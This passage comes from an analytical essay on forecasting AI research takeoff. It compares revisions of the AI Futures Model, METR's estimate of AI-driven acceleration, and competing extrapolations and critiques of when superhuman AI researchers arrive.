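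All three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision, so this pattern suggests the forecasters were reacting too slowly, though three revisions are too few to be sure. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters in general have reacted too slowly, and should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting about their own progress months before METR confirmed it. He also worries that some people are now overreacting.

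The revisions before November mainly concerned when takeoff would begin, so they are weak evidence of whether the forecasts of its length are accurate.

### The November 2026 update

Lifland and colleagues estimated, based on METR's assessment, that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the model had given a probability below 4% to a figure that high by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The new estimate also put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Yet when they regraded the story in August, AI's effect on software research had been much further behind it than the other measures were. Poor measurement probably explains at least as much of this three-month swing as faster progress does.

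Lifland and colleagues then estimated when an SAR would arrive, using several simple extrapolations and their full model:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift, as Anthropic's staff report it, keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks continues on trend | Late 2027 |
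| Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.2 in May as well | Later than February 2027 |

Where the table gives two dates, they rest on different assumptions. For the capabilities index, the later date assumes that staff reports of AI's help are accurate, and the earlier date assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. Most of the simple methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, so their estimates are conservative in that respect. But several of them rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's assessment, so an error in either source would affect every method that uses it.

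The forecasters filtered the model by keeping its equations and parameter ranges but using only the simulations that matched the new figure. In most of these, AI already had good research taste. In the median case, AI's taste matched a median researcher's by September 2026. The filtered model gives an earlier date than the simple extrapolation of taste partly because of this and partly because it includes the effect of further automation. Adding the May figure moves the date later because it removes simulations in which the acceleration rose faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

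Filtering assumes that unlikely parameter values caused the surprise. If the equations are wrong, the remaining simulations may match the 1.7 for the wrong reason. For instance, the AI in these simulations typically has good taste, but the real acceleration may come mostly from coding. In that case, the model would put the SAR too early and make the steps after it too short.

The forecasters looked for mistakes in the model's parameters and structure, but called this work highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates is that AI just short of the AC level already helps with coding much more than they assumed. In that case, the 1.7 would be evidence about coding and would not necessarily mean that taste is improving faster. In August, Halstead had pointed out that the model's input data dated from December and might miss above-trend progress in 2026.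 The 1.7 could also be too high. METR said a pace of 1.3 would not have surprised it, and if AI's share were the same, the AI-driven figure would be only about 1.2.

All the authors now expect an SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Together, these forecasts also imply how likely TED-AI is to follow the SAR within the year. If a forecaster gives the SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance, and expects the SAR to come first, then TED-AI must follow by the end of that year in five out of seven cases where the SAR arrives in 2027.

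Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's assessment contains no evidence about that step. The assessment concerns the automation of AI research, and it gives no reason to change their view to people who expect a long gap, because they usually argue that AI will lack data in other fields.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and in a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also distrusts the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best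 models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. He takes that to imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

Those two effects together would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, well short of METR's doubling. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift was probably higher than 1.3. The OpenAI survey is also a weak guide to Anthropic, because it covers another company and compares new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute is harder to dismiss, and Anthropic could settle it by publishing how much compute its researchers use.

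### Models that agree now and disagree later

Even a perfect match with current data wouldn't show which takeoff model is right. Two invented versions of the AI Futures Model illustrate this. Both use the real model's median value for how quickly ideas get harder to find (β = 0.315). In both, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in October 2026, and the SAR arrives a year later, after a 30-fold gain in software efficiency. By then, software efficiency is growing tenfold every five months, and the company buys no more chips after the SAR arrives.

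The versions differ in m, which determines how much AI's research taste improves with better software. The slow version starts with better taste, so both reach the SAR level on the same date.

| | Fast version (m = 0.4) | Slow version (m = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven acceleration, October 2026 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| AI's taste compared with the best researcher's, October 2026 | One quarter | One half |
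| Gain in taste from a tenfold gain in software | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| SAR | October 2027 | October 2027 |
| Taste 10 times the best researcher's, roughly a SIAR | August 2028 | February 2032 |
| Taste 100 times the best researcher's | February 2029 | 2048 |

The time from the SAR to the tenfold gain in taste, in years, is:

(10^((β − m)/m) − 1) ÷ (5.53 × (β − m))

The 5.53 comes from the speed of software progress when the SAR arrives. The fast version takes ten months, and the slow one takes more than four years. Buying more chips would shorten the slow version's delays, especially the last one.

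The fast and slow versions are hard to tell apart before the SAR. The slow one gets a little more of its acceleration from AI's research taste and a little less from coding, but a graph of overall progress can't show the difference. A single test of research taste would have to distinguish a quarter of the best researcher's ability from half of it. Two tests a year apart would be more useful, because in that year AI's taste improves fourfold in the fast version and only twofold in the slow one. Repeated tests of research taste are therefore the best early evidence about the step from SAR to SIAR, provided they cover both work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check.

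### Back-tests and dated predictions

In a back-test, forecasters give a model only the data available at some past date and compare its output with what happened next. A comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quotes Scott Alexander's review of two earlier compute-based models, by Cotra and Davidson. Both models' forecasts of company spending and the price of computing power were close. But both used a rate of 30% a year for improvement in algorithms, and the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve less than fourfold at the lower rate and 243-fold at the higher one.

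Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of a single image-recognition task. This is worrying for takeoff models because they depend heavily on progress in algorithms. Back-tests can check how well a model describes algorithmic progress while humans do most of the research, so they are mainly relevant to the period leading up to the AC and the SAR. They can't show whether the same relationship holds once AI has better research taste than any human.

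Forecasts of when the SAR will arrive can soon be tested. If no SAR exists by early 2028, the November forecast will look much too aggressive. The TED-AI result will be weaker evidence of which author was right, because forecasts of 65% and 35% differ by a factor of less than two, whatever happens. The 4% forecast was more informative because it was so low. A rival model that gave the same result a 20% chance would have gained a fivefold advantage.

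A forecast of the time from AC to SAR can't be tested until AI has reached both levels and people agree on when it did. OpenAI's question about giving up colleagues could help date them, since the AI Futures Project defines both levels by such a choice. If companies asked every few months what share of their engineers respondents would give up rather than work without AI, the answers should approach 100% as the AC gets close.

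### Trends in uplift

Labour uplift is the most direct sign of progress towards the SAR, but its size depends on which tasks people count. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work, which lies between the two.

For example, suppose AI makes charts ten times as fast and helps with nothing else. A researcher used to spend 36 hours a week thinking and 4 making charts. With AI, the same work takes 36.4 hours, an uplift of 1.1. But charts now take so little time that the researcher makes many more of them, and spends 30 hours a week thinking and 10 making charts. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 130 hours, an uplift of 3.25. Reported uplift can therefore keep rising just because people take on more of the work that AI does well.

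Better measurements would be worth the effort, and Redwood Research considers them hard but possible. Measuring labour uplift and overall progress at the same time would also test how much a shortage of compute slows research. Forecasters disagree about how much uplift it takes to double the speed of progress. In July 2026 Kwa guessed about 3.5 times, and Cotra now puts it at around ten. Anthropic said in April that it would take about ten times the fourfold gain it had observed, which implies about 40. Their definitions of progress differ, but the range is still very wide.

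If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and software accounts for half of progress, a 40-fold uplift should make overall progress about 3.7 times as fast. If the pace of progress had only doubled by then, the multipliers of 25 for an SAR and 250 for a SIAR would look much too high, and the steps after the SAR would take far longer than *Takeoff Forecast* predicts.

### Timing successive doublings

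The most direct test of acceleration is whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, applied this test to METR's time horizon, which had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. The last two figures imply that each doubling took roughly 15% less time than the previous one, close to the 10% that titotal criticised.

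In METR's later data, the doubling time is about 131 days for the whole period since 2023, which removes most of the apparent acceleration after that year. The time horizon is also the wrong quantity for testing the later steps, because it can double faster when companies spend more on training, even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

The key measurement for the step from SAR to SIAR is how long the progress multiplier takes to double, after allowing for added chips. A first estimate of b would require measuring two doublings. Suppose the first takes six months, and going from the SAR to ASI takes six doublings. If b is 0.7, the second doubling takes about four months, and only seven months remain after that. If b is 1.2, the second takes about seven months, and almost four years remain. Two doublings would be enough to distinguish these cases clearly, but in the fast case more than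 half of the takeoff would already be over. The measurements would also have to improve, because METR's range for Anthropic's pace, from 1.3 to 3, is wider than one doubling.

None of these measurements covers the step from SIAR to ASI, which depends on how well skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Evaluators could start studying that now by checking, whenever a new model is better at AI research, how much it has improved in fields such as law or medicine that its developer did not specifically train it for. Large gains would support Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate of two months for this step, and small ones would count against it.
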